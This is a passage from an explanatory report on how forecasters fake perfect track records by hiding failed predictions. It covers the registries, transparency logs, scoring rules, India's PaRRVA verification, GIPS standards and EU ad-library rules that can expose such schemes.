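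Requiring a longer run of correct predictions doesn't help much. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reported that Todd had timestamped 750 million files, and the title of Todd's own post mentions a single Bitcoin transaction. That many commitments would cover every possible sequence of outcomes for 29 yes-or-no events. Requiring 23 correct predictions could make the email scheme too expensive, but it would barely affect someone who can make commitments for free.

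The timestamp's structure also doesn't show whether a prediction was selected from many. An OpenTimestamps proof lists the steps that connect one hash to the Bitcoin ledger. Combining a prediction with 1,023 rejected ones adds ten steps to the proof, but so does combining it with 1,023 strangers' documents.

A prediction registry needs to identify who made each entry. RFC 3161 timestamps deliberately omit this information, which makes it harder to count one person's predictions. The timestamping authority must not examine the hash, except to check its length, and must not name the requester in the timestamp. These rules protect a company that wants to date a confidential contract. Each timestamp has a unique serial number, but the numbers don't reveal which timestamps belong to the same person.

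Haber and Stornetta's scheme comes closer because each certificate includes the client's identity. They also suggested that a company could log its documents' hashes each day and timestamp the log, which would show whether anyone had later destroyed a document. But the log would miss any document the company never entered.

### What a complete record requires

Each rule in the table closes a way of hiding failures.

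| Requirement | What a dishonest forecaster could do without it |
|---|---|
| One verified identity per forecaster | Enter each possible sequence under a different name |
| A public count of every forecaster's entries | Make 20 predictions and claim to have made ten |
| Compulsory disclosure after the outcome | Reveal the correct predictions and keep the others secret |
| Precise questions with a named source for the result | Decide afterwards what a prediction meant |
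| No deletion | Remove the failures before customers look |
| Scoring of every entry | Advertise the average of the best ten entries out of 100 |

A precise question would be whether the S&P 500 will close higher on March 31, 2027 than on February 26, 2027, according to the index provider's published closing values. The registry should also decide in advance what happens if the source publishes no result or corrects it later. Otherwise, forecasters will argue for canceling the questions they got wrong.

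Forecasters who sell their predictions won't want to publish them before the event. The registry could publish the question and use a commitment to keep only the answer secret. It could keep a copy of each answer to make disclosure compulsory, but then its staff could leak the answers or trade on them. A safer rule is to give the worst possible score to any answer the forecaster doesn't reveal by a deadline, so that hiding a failure can never improve the record.

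A ban on deletion may conflict with the law if an entry contains libel or someone's private information. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* addresses a similar problem in a public directory of encryption keys by putting only hashes in the permanent log and keeping the originals in an ordinary database. With the same design, a registry operator could remove the text of a prediction and still count the entry.

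The operator could also abuse the power to remove text to hide a forecaster's failures, because outsiders can't tell a lost text from one the operator refuses to show. The registry should score each entry before removing its text, and publish the reason for the removal.

### Scoring every entry

The *Brier score* is a common way to score forecasts given as probabilities. For n forecasts it is

(1/n) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²],

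where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Here is an invented record of four forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates? | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Will the stock index rise this month? | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Will the company report a profit? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
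| Will oil end the year above $100? | 30% | No | 0.09 |

The average is 0.125. If the forecaster left out the stock index forecast, her average would improve to 0.047, so omitting one failure can make a decent record look outstanding. If she refused to reveal that forecast and the registry scored it as 1, her average would be 0.285, which is worse than if she had said 50% every time.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

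(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse.

Scoring every entry defeats the attack of committing to every possible sequence of predictions. The 1,024 sequences contain 10,240 individual predictions, each made with complete certainty. Half are right and score 0, while the other half are wrong and score 1. The average score is 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

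### Logs that reveal deletions

These rules work only if the operator follows them. An operator might delete a paying customer's failed predictions or show investors a different version of the record. Websites have faced a similar problem with certificate authorities, which sign certificates to confirm that an encryption key belongs to a particular site. A wrongly issued certificate can help an attacker impersonate the site. A system called Certificate Transparency makes authorities record their certificates in public logs. People found several improper Symantec certificates through these logs (Treitz, 2026, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*).

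The logs use a *Merkle tree*, which combines the hashes of all the entries into one. With eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, leaving four hashes, then two, then one. The operator signs this last hash, called the root.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: one for the fourth entry, one for the first two entries together, and one for the last four. Anyone can combine these with the third entry and check the result against the signed root. For a log of a million entries, an *inclusion proof* like this takes only about 20 hashes.

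A *consistency proof* uses a similar set of hashes to show that a new version of the log contains everything in the old one, with additions only at the end. If an operator deletes last month's failed prediction, it can't produce a valid consistency proof for anyone who saved last month's root.

An inclusion proof still doesn't show that a list is complete. Valsorda's directory can prove that an encryption key is in the log, but not that it is the owner's latest. Similarly, the Go Checksum Database, a log of software packages written in the programming language Go, can't efficiently prove that a list of a package's versions is complete.

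For predictions, the simplest solution is to download the whole log and count each forecaster's entries. At 200 bytes an entry, a million predictions would take up only 200 megabytes. Transparency.dev, a project that develops these logs, has also designed a *Verifiable Index*, which would list every entry matching a search and let outsiders check that the index was built correctly. The design page describes it as experimental, although Valsorda expected it to be ready for general use before the end of 2026.

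Another solution is to number each forecaster's predictions. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a way to prove how many versions of a user's key a log contains. Numbering starts at 0. If the latest version is 6, the operator first proves that versions 0, 1 and 3 exist and that 7 doesn't, then proves that 5 and 6 exist. The operator could not prove a different latest version from the same log. A customer could use this method to check that a forecaster with ten correct predictions had entered no others.

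### Comparing what different people see

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs where there should be one and show them to different people, which is called *equivocation*. Each log can pass every consistency check, because a consistency proof compares a log only with earlier versions that the same person has seen. As in a split-prediction scheme, people can expose the fraud only by comparing what they received.

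*CONIKS*, a system that Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015) designed for encrypted messaging, makes this comparison easier. The messaging provider regularly signs a short summary of its directory of encryption keys, and each user's software can compare the summary it received with those that other users received. Two different signed summaries for the same period prove that the provider cheated.

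According to the CONIKS project, this detects an attack only after the provider has published conflicting summaries. By then, an eavesdropper on a messaging service may already have read some messages. The delay matters less for a prediction registry, because an investor can wait until the summaries have been compared before paying.

Getting people to compare what they have seen is harder. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) found that most proposed systems relied on users making such comparisons, but that the few existing methods for doing so were not suited to near-term use. If users exchange information through the operator's own server, the operator can also alter their messages.

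*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) proposes a solution based on users' contact lists. Each user's software signs the summary it received and sends it to that user's contacts, and occasionally two contacts check with each other outside the system. As long as the operator hasn't compromised too many users who are close together in the network, either everyone gets the same summary or at least one honest user gets proof of cheating.

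The design assumes that every user is always online, so it is not ready to deploy. It may also suit messaging better than predictions, because people on a fraudster's mailing list often share no contacts.

### Witnesses

It is more practical to have independent organizations, called *witnesses*, compare versions of the log. A witness remembers the last version it signed, and signs a new one only if the operator proves it is consistent with the old one. Customers accept a version only if enough witnesses have signed it. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to confirm that an operator has deleted nothing, but detecting two conflicting logs takes several.

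How many is enough depends on the number of signatures that customers require. If they require m signatures from n witnesses, any two versions they accept must have at least

2m − n

signers in common. An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions, so the operator needs at least that many dishonest ones. When customers require two signatures out of three, one dishonest witness is enough. Requiring four out of five raises the number to three.

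Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses, but one of the three belongs to Geomys, which also runs the directory. Geomys could show a different version to each of the other two witnesses and sign both versions itself. There is no sign that it has done so, and anyone who compared the outside witnesses' versions could discover it. To avoid this problem, a prediction registry should not count its own signature as a witness's.

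Valsorda added the log, its privacy protections and the witness checks in fewer than 500 lines of code, so building a registry with these features would not take much code. Finding enough dependable witnesses may be harder. Transparency.dev reported that custodians were running 15 purpose-built witness devices, but that a single Google team, TrustFabric, was responsible for the whole network, and it called for more independent organizations to take part.

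In April 2026, the only TrustFabric witnesses that Transparency.dev listed were test and pre-release ones, and TrustFabric was still preparing one for full service. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also offered test and pre-release witnesses. A prediction registry could recruit its own witnesses, such as universities, newspapers and consumer groups. They wouldn't need to know anything about forecasting, because witnesses don't examine the content of the entries.

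### Multiple identities

A person with 1,024 identities can cover every combination of outcomes for ten yes-or-no events and then advertise the one perfect record. If each verified identity cost $50, an invented figure, all 1,024 would cost $51,200. That cost would deter someone selling cheap newsletters, but perhaps not someone seeking large investments.

Companies could get around the rule more easily by registering each employee or subsidiary as a separate forecaster, much as fund companies incubate several funds. The registry should therefore record who controls each account and show all of a company's accounts together. It should also link each new account to the forecaster's earlier ones, so that a forecaster can't abandon a bad record and start again.

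Identity checks can't remove selection among honest forecasters. If enough people guess, somebody will get ten out of ten. A registry that ranks this person first is selecting a record by its result, even if every record it holds is complete. It should publish the number of forecasters, including those who have stopped, so that readers can allow for it as they would for the number of trials behind a backtest.

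### Predictions made outside the registry

Someone could also keep a small, honest record in the registry while emailing opposite predictions to different customers. Customers can guard against this by ignoring any prediction that arrives without an inclusion proof. Go's software automatically checks such a proof for each package it downloads. To get proofs for two opposite predictions, the sender would have to put both in the log under one name, and the registry would eventually publish and score them.

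A registry helps only if people check it, and many investors don't even check whether a firm is authorized. An email program or AI assistant could check the registry for them, but only if forecasters used a common format.

A forecaster could also enter cautious predictions in the registry and sell riskier ones elsewhere. The public record would then be complete, but customers could learn little from it about the predictions they were buying. Investors would need to check whether the registry scores the same predictions that the forecaster sells.

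### Easy and vague questions

A forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by choosing easy questions. If an event happens 95% of the time, someone who always says 95% has an expected score of 0.0475, far better than the 0.125 in the earlier example. The registry can correct for this with a *skill score*:

1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

The baseline could be the event's usual frequency, which the registry would have to fix in advance. A forecaster who always predicts that frequency gets a skill score of zero.

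Base rates are hard to estimate for unusual events, and a forecaster who helps set them could make them too easy to beat. If many people answer the same questions, the registry can compare their scores directly, which avoids part of this problem. The registry should also show which questions each person skipped, since a forecaster who answers only the easier ones will look better than someone who answers them all.

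A forecaster who words a prediction vaguely could later claim that a small price drop was the "crash" he had predicted. To prevent this, someone other than the forecaster should approve the wording before the entry becomes final, and the registry should publish its reasons whenever it settles a disputed result.

### A corrupt operator

An operator that wanted to help a favored forecaster could try to insert a correct prediction after the event, but the entry would be missing from the version that witnesses signed beforehand. If it deleted a failed prediction, the consistency proof would fail. To show some customers a false version, it would need enough dishonest witnesses to sign it.

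The operator could also show an investor last month's copy of the log, which has genuine signatures but leaves out a recent failure. Valsorda noticed a similar weakness in the directory's monitoring tool and suggested checking the dates on the witnesses' signatures.

A registry's operator can also cheat by giving a forecaster a signed receipt for a prediction and never entering the prediction in the log. Treitz analyzed this kind of attack on Certificate Transparency, in which a log's operator promises to include a certificate but leaves it out. Having users compare versions of the log did not remove the need to trust the operator, because an entry missing from every version causes no contradiction.

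Auditing the receipts removed that need. Some Chrome users let their browser send receipts to Google, which checks that the certificates are in the logs. In a prediction registry, the forecaster may be helping the operator hide a failure, so customers or an independent auditor would have to audit the receipts.

Logs and witnesses can't prevent an operator from approving false identities or recording the wrong result. Anyone can look up the correct result in the named source and recalculate the score. False identities are harder to detect from outside, so the registry needs an auditor who can inspect its identity checks. The risk of approving false identities is greater if forecasters pay for their listings, because the operator then loses money by rejecting them.

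### Preregistered studies

Scientists use a similar safeguard when they *preregister* a study, recording its hypothesis and method before collecting the data so readers can check that the hypothesis came first. But someone could register 20 plans and report only the one that worked. If all 20 hypotheses are false and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to succeed. Some registration websites let researchers keep a plan private, which can make the other 19 hard to find.

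This is less of a problem when every plan requires a new experiment, because running 20 experiments costs far more than making 1,024 commitments. It is more serious when the data already exist, because the researcher can write several plans for analyzing them, much as an index designer can try many formulas on old prices.

Leading medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial publicly before enrolling the first patient. Outsiders can then look for trials that never reported a result, although they still have to find out why. Some journals also accept or reject a study based on its question and method, before its results are known, which removes much of the incentive to hide a disappointing result. A prediction registry has a similar effect when it publishes every score, with or without the forecaster's approval.

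### Content-provenance labels

A *content-provenance label* is signed information attached to a file, such as an image or video, that records the file's origin and edits. Such a label might have exposed the altered list of World Cup predictions. It can also show which AI program produced a video, if nobody has removed the label.

But a label describes only the file it belongs to. If someone made 1,024 videos with different predictions, each could have an accurate label, as could every email in a split-prediction scheme. A viewer who checked the winning video's label would correctly conclude that it was genuine but learn nothing about the other 1,023.

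A label could include the prediction's entry number in a registry to help viewers find the forecaster's full record. Without a registry, a numbered label doesn't prove that the record is complete, because a forecaster could label several different videos "prediction 1".

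## Registries and verified records in use

India has something close to an official prediction registry. Its markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), used to forbid investment advisers and stock analysts from mentioning past performance in advertisements. SEBI now allows this only if the Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (PaRRVA) has verified the figures.

### How PaRRVA works

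SEBI set out the framework in April 2025, in SEBI's *Recognition and operationalization of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (PaRRVA)* (2025). Registered investment advisers and research analysts can use the service, as can companies that supply trading algorithms through stock brokers, and brokers that offer any of these services themselves. SEBI later chose CARE Ratings, a credit rating company, as the agency and the National Stock Exchange (NSE) as its data center. The process works like this:

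1. Advisers and analysts send their recommendations to NSE, either when they give them to clients or at the end of the day, depending on the type of recommendation.
2. NSE collects market data from exchanges and other institutions, and mutual fund values from the fund industry's association.
3. NSE calculates the returns and risks, using a method that CARE sets and must publish.
4. CARE, which is responsible for the whole verification, puts the results on a public website.

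The filing deadline makes it hard to benefit from leaving recommendations out. Suppose an analyst tells half her clients that a share will rise over the next month and the other half that it will fall. She has to file by the end of the day, before she knows which prediction is right. If she files both, her record will include the failure. If she files one, she has an even chance of filing the wrong one.

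This protection fails for tips that clients are meant to act on and close out within a day, if the analyst can wait until the evening to file them. She could give ten, see five fail and file only the other five. The circular does not specify which types of recommendation can wait, so an investor looking at a record of one-day tips would need to check the filing time in CARE's published method.

SEBI requires users of the service to accept a duty to supply complete data, but it also requires a disclaimer that the verification relies on the data they submit. NISM's *The Death of the “Screenshot Track Record”* (2026), an article from SEBI's training institute, describes NSE as holding the complete record of recommendations, which is true only if analysts file everything. The circular requires CARE to publish results but not the individual recommendations, so a client who received a bad tip may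 have no way to check that the analyst filed it.

### The ban on showing only the winners

NISM gives the example of an analyst who makes 100 recommendations in a year, of which 20 do very well, 30 are mediocre and 50 lose money. The analyst advertises only the 20. Under SEBI's rules, the advertisement would have to give the number and range of gains and losses across all 100 recommendations. The analyst also could not name individual stocks, pick convenient dates or advertise what a particular client earned. Every advertisement must link to a summary of the results on CARE's website.

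A company that advertises one of its verified portfolios or algorithms must also state how many of them PaRRVA verified over the same period and the range of their results. An investor can use that number to apply the quick test for the best of many trials.

The range is less useful, because an analyst with 60 gains of up to 80% and 40 losses of up to 50% could have made or lost money overall, depending on the size of the typical gain and loss. An investor should therefore read the linked summary before drawing any conclusion from the advertisement.

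### Why verification starts at enrollment

PaRRVA verifies only the period after an adviser joins, according to SEBI's *Ease of doing business* (2025). NSE did not record earlier recommendations before their outcomes were known, so it would have to rely on the adviser's own list, which could leave out the failures. Starting at enrollment also removes most of the benefit of incubation, because a company that tests 20 algorithms in private and submits the best one cannot count the private returns.

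Under PaRRVA, even an honest adviser with 20 years of good results starts with no verified record. Industry associations asked SEBI to let their members use older results, and SEBI agreed to a temporary arrangement. An adviser or analyst may show a client a record from before PaRRVA began if a professional accountant has certified it and the client has specifically asked for it. They must send it privately, with a warning that PaRRVA has not verified it.

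Keeping these records private prevents unverified figures from appearing in advertisements, but it also makes the records harder to compare. An adviser could send each client the results of a different portfolio, and the clients would probably not find out. An accountant can confirm that the returns are correct without knowing whether any recommendations are missing, so an investor should treat the certified record like any other list produced after the outcomes were known.

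SEBI launched a pilot on December 8, 2025 (SEBI, 2026), and regular service began on May 4, 2026. SEBI's *Operationalisation of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (“PaRRVA”)* (2026) allowed the older certified records until May 3, 2028, but only for advisers and analysts who enrolled by August 3, 2026. SEBI's *Extension of timeline for enrolment with PaRRVA* (2026) moved the enrollment deadline to September 3.

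SEBI's circulars apply the August enrollment deadline only to people who want to use older records. NISM wrote that it applied to everyone who wanted to show past performance, and advised investors to treat a failure to enroll by then as a bad sign. But an adviser who doesn't advertise results doesn't need to enroll, so absence from PaRRVA is a warning sign only if the adviser also claims a track record.

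### Enrollment, cost and short records

About 360 advisers and analysts had joined the platform by October 2026, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard's *Sebi nudges brokerage firms to join return verification platform* (2026). They included more than 250 of India's roughly 2,270 registered analysts and about 110 of its 1,048 registered advisers, or around 11% of each group. Four large brokers had joined, but no algorithm providers had. The sources said SEBI had been encouraging more brokers to join.

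Cost was the main complaint. A large broker that offers advice or research can pay a fixed 10 million rupees a year or pay according to use, and smaller brokers pay less. An unnamed person in the industry told Business Standard that everything about the platform was great "except its cost". Pankaj Prasade, who runs PaRRVA at CARE, said enrollment had been robust. Enrollment of 11% five months after launch is low for a system meant to protect investors generally, but some of the other 89% may never have wanted to advertise their results.

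New users must send their recommendations through the platform for 90 days before they get verified results, and 90 days is too short to tell skill from luck. If all 360 participants had no skill and made independent recommendations, the best of them would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 6 over that period.

The April 2025 circular requires CARE to keep verified results for at least five years but doesn't expressly require the website to keep displaying them. If the results of advisers who leave after a bad year disappear from public view, the remaining records will look better than those of the full group.

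CARE earns fees from the people whose records it verifies, which gives it a reason to please them. SEBI's main safeguard is an oversight committee that commissions an audit every six months and monitors the fees. The committee's independent members must outnumber those from CARE and NSE, which NISM considers a protection against undue influence. But SEBI lets representatives of the businesses that PaRRVA verifies count as independent members, and they may prefer lenient rules too.

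### Sellers outside PaRRVA

Unregistered sellers can't get a PaRRVA record, and many of them reach investors through social media. Outlook Money reported on a study of 48 people who give financial advice online in India. About 16 of them (33%) explicitly recommended stocks, but only about three (6%) had registered with SEBI, so at least 13 were recommending stocks without being registered. The sample was too small to show how common this is across the country.

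CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, found that some unregistered advisers also hold seminars or run private groups, where their recommendations are hard for regulators to see. These sellers can keep posting screenshots of winning trades. They could also forge a PaRRVA certificate, but an investor can guard against this by finding the agency's website independently and looking up the seller there. This is a stronger check than looking up a company's Form ADV, because PaRRVA publishes its own calculations.

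### Counting every account under the GIPS standards

Investment managers elsewhere have a voluntary way to show that they haven't reported only their best account. CFA Institute launched the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) in 1999, according to Chief Investment Officer's *As OCIO Assets Grow, GIPS Standards Aim to Bring Consistency*. A manager that follows them must group accounts with a similar strategy into a *composite* and report the group's average return. CFA Institute's *GIPS® Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020) specifies an average weighted by assets, so larger accounts count for more.

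Suppose a manager has three accounts that follow the same strategy. One holds $10 million and gains 12%, another holds $30 million and gains 4%, and the third holds $60 million and loses 2%. The composite return is

0.1 × 12% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.6 × (−2%) = 1.2%.

An advertisement showing only the smallest account would give a return ten times as high.

Until 2020, managers had to put every real, fee-paying account in at least one composite if they had discretion over how to invest it. CFA Institute's *Ten Takeaways from the GIPS® Standards Conference* (2020) explains that this rule still applies to accounts that belong to a single client, but funds with many investors have to go into a composite only if they fit its definition. A composite's performance must come from real assets, so managers can't include backtests or model portfolios.

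The rule doesn't prevent incubation. A company doesn't have to count its private fund if the fund holds only the company's own money and pays no fees. A manager can also have ten composites and advertise only the best one. Managers don't have to update reports for composites they aren't marketing unless a potential client asks for them. An investor can therefore ask for the manager's list of composites and then request reports on the ones missing from the brochure.

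The standards also make it harder to rewrite a record quietly. A manager that finds a material error in a report must correct it, disclose the change and send the new version to current clients who received the old one. Each manager decides what counts as material but must write down its policy.

Accounts can also drop out because they fall below a minimum size. *2025 Trends in GIPS Compliance*, from the compliance consultancy ACA Global, found that 51% of 785 verified firms set minimums for their composites. Firms have good reason to do this, since a very small account may be unable to hold every investment in the strategy. But a manager could choose the minimum after seeing which accounts did badly, so an investor should ask when the manager set it and whether it has changed.

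CFA Institute (2024) reported that all of the world's 25 largest asset managers and 85 of the largest 100 claim to follow the standards, although some make the claim for only part of their assets. Among firms that manage an institution's investments on its behalf, only a quarter claimed compliance in September 2023, according to Chief Investment Officer.

These figures count managers' claims of compliance, which may be wrong. Managers must notify CFA Institute every year and state whether they have had an outside verification in the past 24 months (CFA Institute, 2026). But the institute's public list, *Organizations Claiming Compliance with the GIPS® Standards*, warns that the institute doesn't review the claims or enforce compliance. An investor who finds a manager on the list has confirmed only that the manager claims compliance, and should ask for the outside verifier's report.

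### Forecasting platforms and bet trackers

Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open ask many people the same questions and write rules in advance for settling each one. They record when each person made a forecast and score it once the result is known, so a user can't add a correct forecast afterward or delete a wrong one from the score. Outsiders still have to trust the platform's database unless the platform also publishes a log that independent witnesses check.

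The weak point of these records is identity, because many users go by nicknames and can often open a second account with another email address, even if the platform's rules forbid it. If one person opened 1,000 accounts and guessed at random on 100 even-money questions, the best account would typically get about 66 right. Over 1,000 questions, the best would get only about 55% right. A score of 66 out of 100 under a nickname is therefore weak evidence of skill, while 660 out of 1,000 would be very strong evidence.

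Sports-bet tracking services vary in how they collect records. If a tipster can type in bets after the games, the service is only storing the tipster's claims. A service that accepts picks only before the event can prove when the tipster made them, but it should also check that bookmakers were offering the listed odds. Importing bets directly from a bookmaker shows that the tipster placed them with real money. Even then, a tipster with accounts at five bookmakers could import only the most successful account.

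Requiring real money offers limited protection because bets on opposite sides mostly cancel out. At common American odds, a bettor risks $110 to win $100, so betting on both teams loses $10 of every $220 staked, or about 4.5%. The sender in the letter scheme would lose about $930 in total by betting $10 on each of the 2,046 predictions. Checking customers' identities is a better defense, since the scheme would need 1,024 accounts.

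### Copy-trading leaderboards and prediction markets

On a copy-trading platform such as eToro, customers can automatically copy another customer's trades. The platform carries out the trades, so it has reliable records of their times and prices. But a leaderboard that ranks traders by recent return puts the luckiest at the top, and traders who lost everything may no longer appear. If a platform lets one person run several accounts, that person can make opposite bets in two of them and advertise whichever does better.

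A trader can also make a single account look more successful by closing profitable trades and leaving losing ones open. If the platform counts only closed trades, the trader could show a 95% win rate while the account is losing money. An investor should look at how the account's total value, including open trades, has changed over time, and at the largest fall in that value.

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Polymarket's original exchange records trades on a public digital ledger, so anyone can see when an account bought a contract, and the account's owner can't delete the losses. But each account is tied to a *wallet*, a code that need not reveal who controls it. Someone selling predictions can prove that they own a successful wallet, but not that they have no unsuccessful ones. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, verifies its customers'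 identities, but outsiders can't freely look up all of a customer's trades.

In 2024, Polymarket said that one French trader was behind four large accounts that had bet on Donald Trump to win the US presidential election. The accounts all bet the same way, so the trader was not covering both outcomes to advertise the winner, but the case shows that a visitor looking at one account might see only part of a person's betting. It is hard to measure how often sellers advertise the best of several accounts, because the losing accounts may have no visible connection to them. Investigators can sometimes find a connection by tracing the money that paid for the trades, as the SEC did with the Colorado entities.

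The table compares the systems as sources of evidence about one seller's record.

| System | Identity | Timing | Completeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaRRVA | SEBI-registered sellers | Users file recommendations when they give them or by the end of the day | Includes failures that users file | Enrolled Indian advisers, analysts, brokers and algorithm providers |
| GIPS | Named investment managers | Managers calculate returns afterwards from real accounts | Includes all fee-paying, discretionary single-client accounts above any minimum size, but only some funds | Managers that choose to follow the standards |
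| Forecasting platforms | Often only a nickname | Platform records forecasts before the result | Wrong forecasts stay, but the user may have other accounts | Questions on that platform |
| Bet trackers | Varies by service | Reliable if the service records picks before the event or imports bets from bookmakers | The tipster may leave out other accounts | Bets that the tipster submits or imports |
| Copy-trading leaderboards | Platform may know the customer, but the public may see a nickname | Platform records trades as they happen | Failed accounts may disappear from the ranking | Trades on that platform |
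| Prediction markets on a public ledger | A wallet whose owner may be unknown | Ledger records the time of each trade | Includes all of the wallet's trades on that market, but not the owner's other wallets | Trades on that market |

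## What platforms can disclose about who was shown what

A registry covers only the sellers who join it, but an advertising platform has a record of every ad it shows. Platforms also let advertisers choose who sees each ad, for example by place, age or interests. An adviser could tell people in one city that a share will rise and people in another that it will fall, and neither group would see the other's ad. An outsider can compare the two ads in an *ad library*, a public, searchable archive of the ads a platform has shown.

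Platforms in the EU must also explain to users why they saw a particular ad. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El Fraihi and colleagues, 2026) describes these explanations and ad libraries as separate safeguards. Only the library can reveal that an advertiser told different groups different things. A user might learn from an explanation that the advertiser had chosen her city, but not what the same advertiser told people elsewhere.

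### The 2024 ads about Kamala Harris

Future Coalition PAC ran contradictory ads of this kind before the 2024 US presidential election. The group, run by the Republican strategist Ray Zaborney, registered on July 3 and showed its first ad on September 1, according to The New York Sun's *Republican-Aligned Group Targets Arab Communities in Michigan With Ads Highlighting Harris Ties*.

In parts of Michigan with many Arab and Muslim voters, the group's ads presented the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris, as a firm supporter of Israel. One called her and her husband, Doug Emhoff, "America's pro-Israel power couple". In Jewish communities in Pennsylvania, its ads accused her of "pandering" to Palestinians and asked why she had supported denying Israel weapons. HuffPost's *Elon Musk Helped Fund The Most Cynical Super PAC Of The 2024* quotes both versions.

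Jewish Insider's *New Republican super PAC airing contradictory ads about Harris' Israel record* (2024) reported the contradiction in September. Other reporters used the platforms' data to find where each version had run. Al Jazeera's *How Republican-linked ads stir Israel tensions to undermine Kamala Harris* (2024) used data from Google. 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting Muslims* used Snapchat's published targeting data, which showed the ZIP codes the group had chosen.

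An ad library alone didn't reveal who paid for the ads. The group's October filing with the Federal Election Commission showed that its entire $3 million budget came from a nonprofit, Building America's Future, which doesn't have to name its donors. The nonprofit had raised about $100 million over four years from roughly a dozen donors. HuffPost cites a Wall Street Journal report that Elon Musk was one of them. 404 Media adds that, according to the Journal, Musk gave tens of millions of dollars to another group, which passed money on to the nonprofit. This is good evidence that Musk helped fund the nonprofit, but not that he chose these ads or knew about them.

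These ads were easier to expose than a split-prediction scheme would be. The group used the same name for both versions, while a fraudster could use a different name for each. The ads were also political, and American ad libraries give the most detail about political ads, so they would show less about an ad for stock tips. The group also sent voters printed mail, which no ad library covers.

Even for political ads, the data have gaps. Meta's US library reports the age, gender and state of the people who saw an ad, but *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) notes that these may differ from the audience the advertiser chose, because the platform's software also decides who sees the ad. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) reports that researchers could not get data on targeting by interests, behavior, job title or location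 from Meta's content library. Investigators need targeting data to show that an advertiser deliberately aimed contradictory predictions at different audiences, though they can identify the contradiction without it.

### What EU law requires platforms to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed general rules on ad libraries. Article 39 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The table lists the information Article 39 requires and how an investigator could use it. The requirements come from the text published by the Council of the EU.

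| Required information | Use in checking for a split |
|---|---|
| The ad's content, subject and product or brand | Read both predictions |
| The person or company the ad is for, and whoever paid if different | Connect the two ads |
| The dates when the ad ran | Confirm that the prediction came before the event |
| Any groups the advertiser aimed at or excluded, and the main criteria | See how the advertiser divided the audience |
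| The number of people reached, with totals by country for targeted groups | Estimate the size of each branch |
| Posts that users have declared as commercial | Find paid promotion by influencers |

The library must let people search by several criteria at once and let software collect the data. It must not contain personal data about the people who saw an ad. The platform must keep every ad for a year after it last ran, so during that time advertisers can't delete a wrong prediction from the library as they could from a social media account. But a forecaster who advertises a three-year record in 2028 could have run contradictory ads in 2026 that are no longer in the library.

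The gap is more serious for ads that the platform has removed as illegal or against its rules. The library must then omit the ad's content, advertiser and payer, and give the reasons for the removal instead. If a platform recognized a split-prediction scheme and removed its ads, the public evidence of the scheme would therefore be removed too.

The rule keeps harmful material from staying online in the library and protects advertisers who may be innocent from public accusation. Regulators can still demand the missing data under Article 40, and approved researchers can apply for data to study risks to the public, but investors can do neither.

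Article 39 also requires platforms to make only "reasonable efforts" to ensure the library is accurate and complete. It doesn't expressly require them to verify advertisers' identities, so the names listed may be false.

### Enforcement against X and TikTok

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. According to Agence Europe, €35 million was for the ad library, €40 million for restricting researchers' access to data, and €45 million for selling blue checkmarks without checking buyers' identities. X's ad library left out the content and topic of ads and the legal entity that had paid for them, and its slow responses made searching harder, according to EU Reporter (2025). An investigator could hardly have used it to find an advertiser showing different predictions to different groups, because it lacked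 both the text of the ads and the payer's name that would have linked them.

In its action plan, X promised better searches, faster responses, more information about each ad and automated access, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to make the changes.

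X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the original decision. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case.

TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok agreed to show each ad as users saw it, include the web addresses the ad links to, and update its ad library faster. The web addresses could be especially useful against split predictions, because two ads under different names may lead to the same site.

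### Political advertising in the EU

Political ads in the EU must also follow *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which has applied in full since October 2025. It requires advertisers to label political ads and name the sponsor, and forbids targeting based on profiles of people's religion or ethnic origin. The Harris ads show how an advertiser might get around such a ban by using ZIP codes as a proxy for religion.

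Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply with its rules for them, but advertisers can still submit such ads without declaring them political. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta's systems missed 92.3% of undeclared political ads in the EU. Article 39 covers all ads, so undeclared ones should still be in the library, but someone who searches only for political ads will miss them.

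### Duties to stop fraudulent ads

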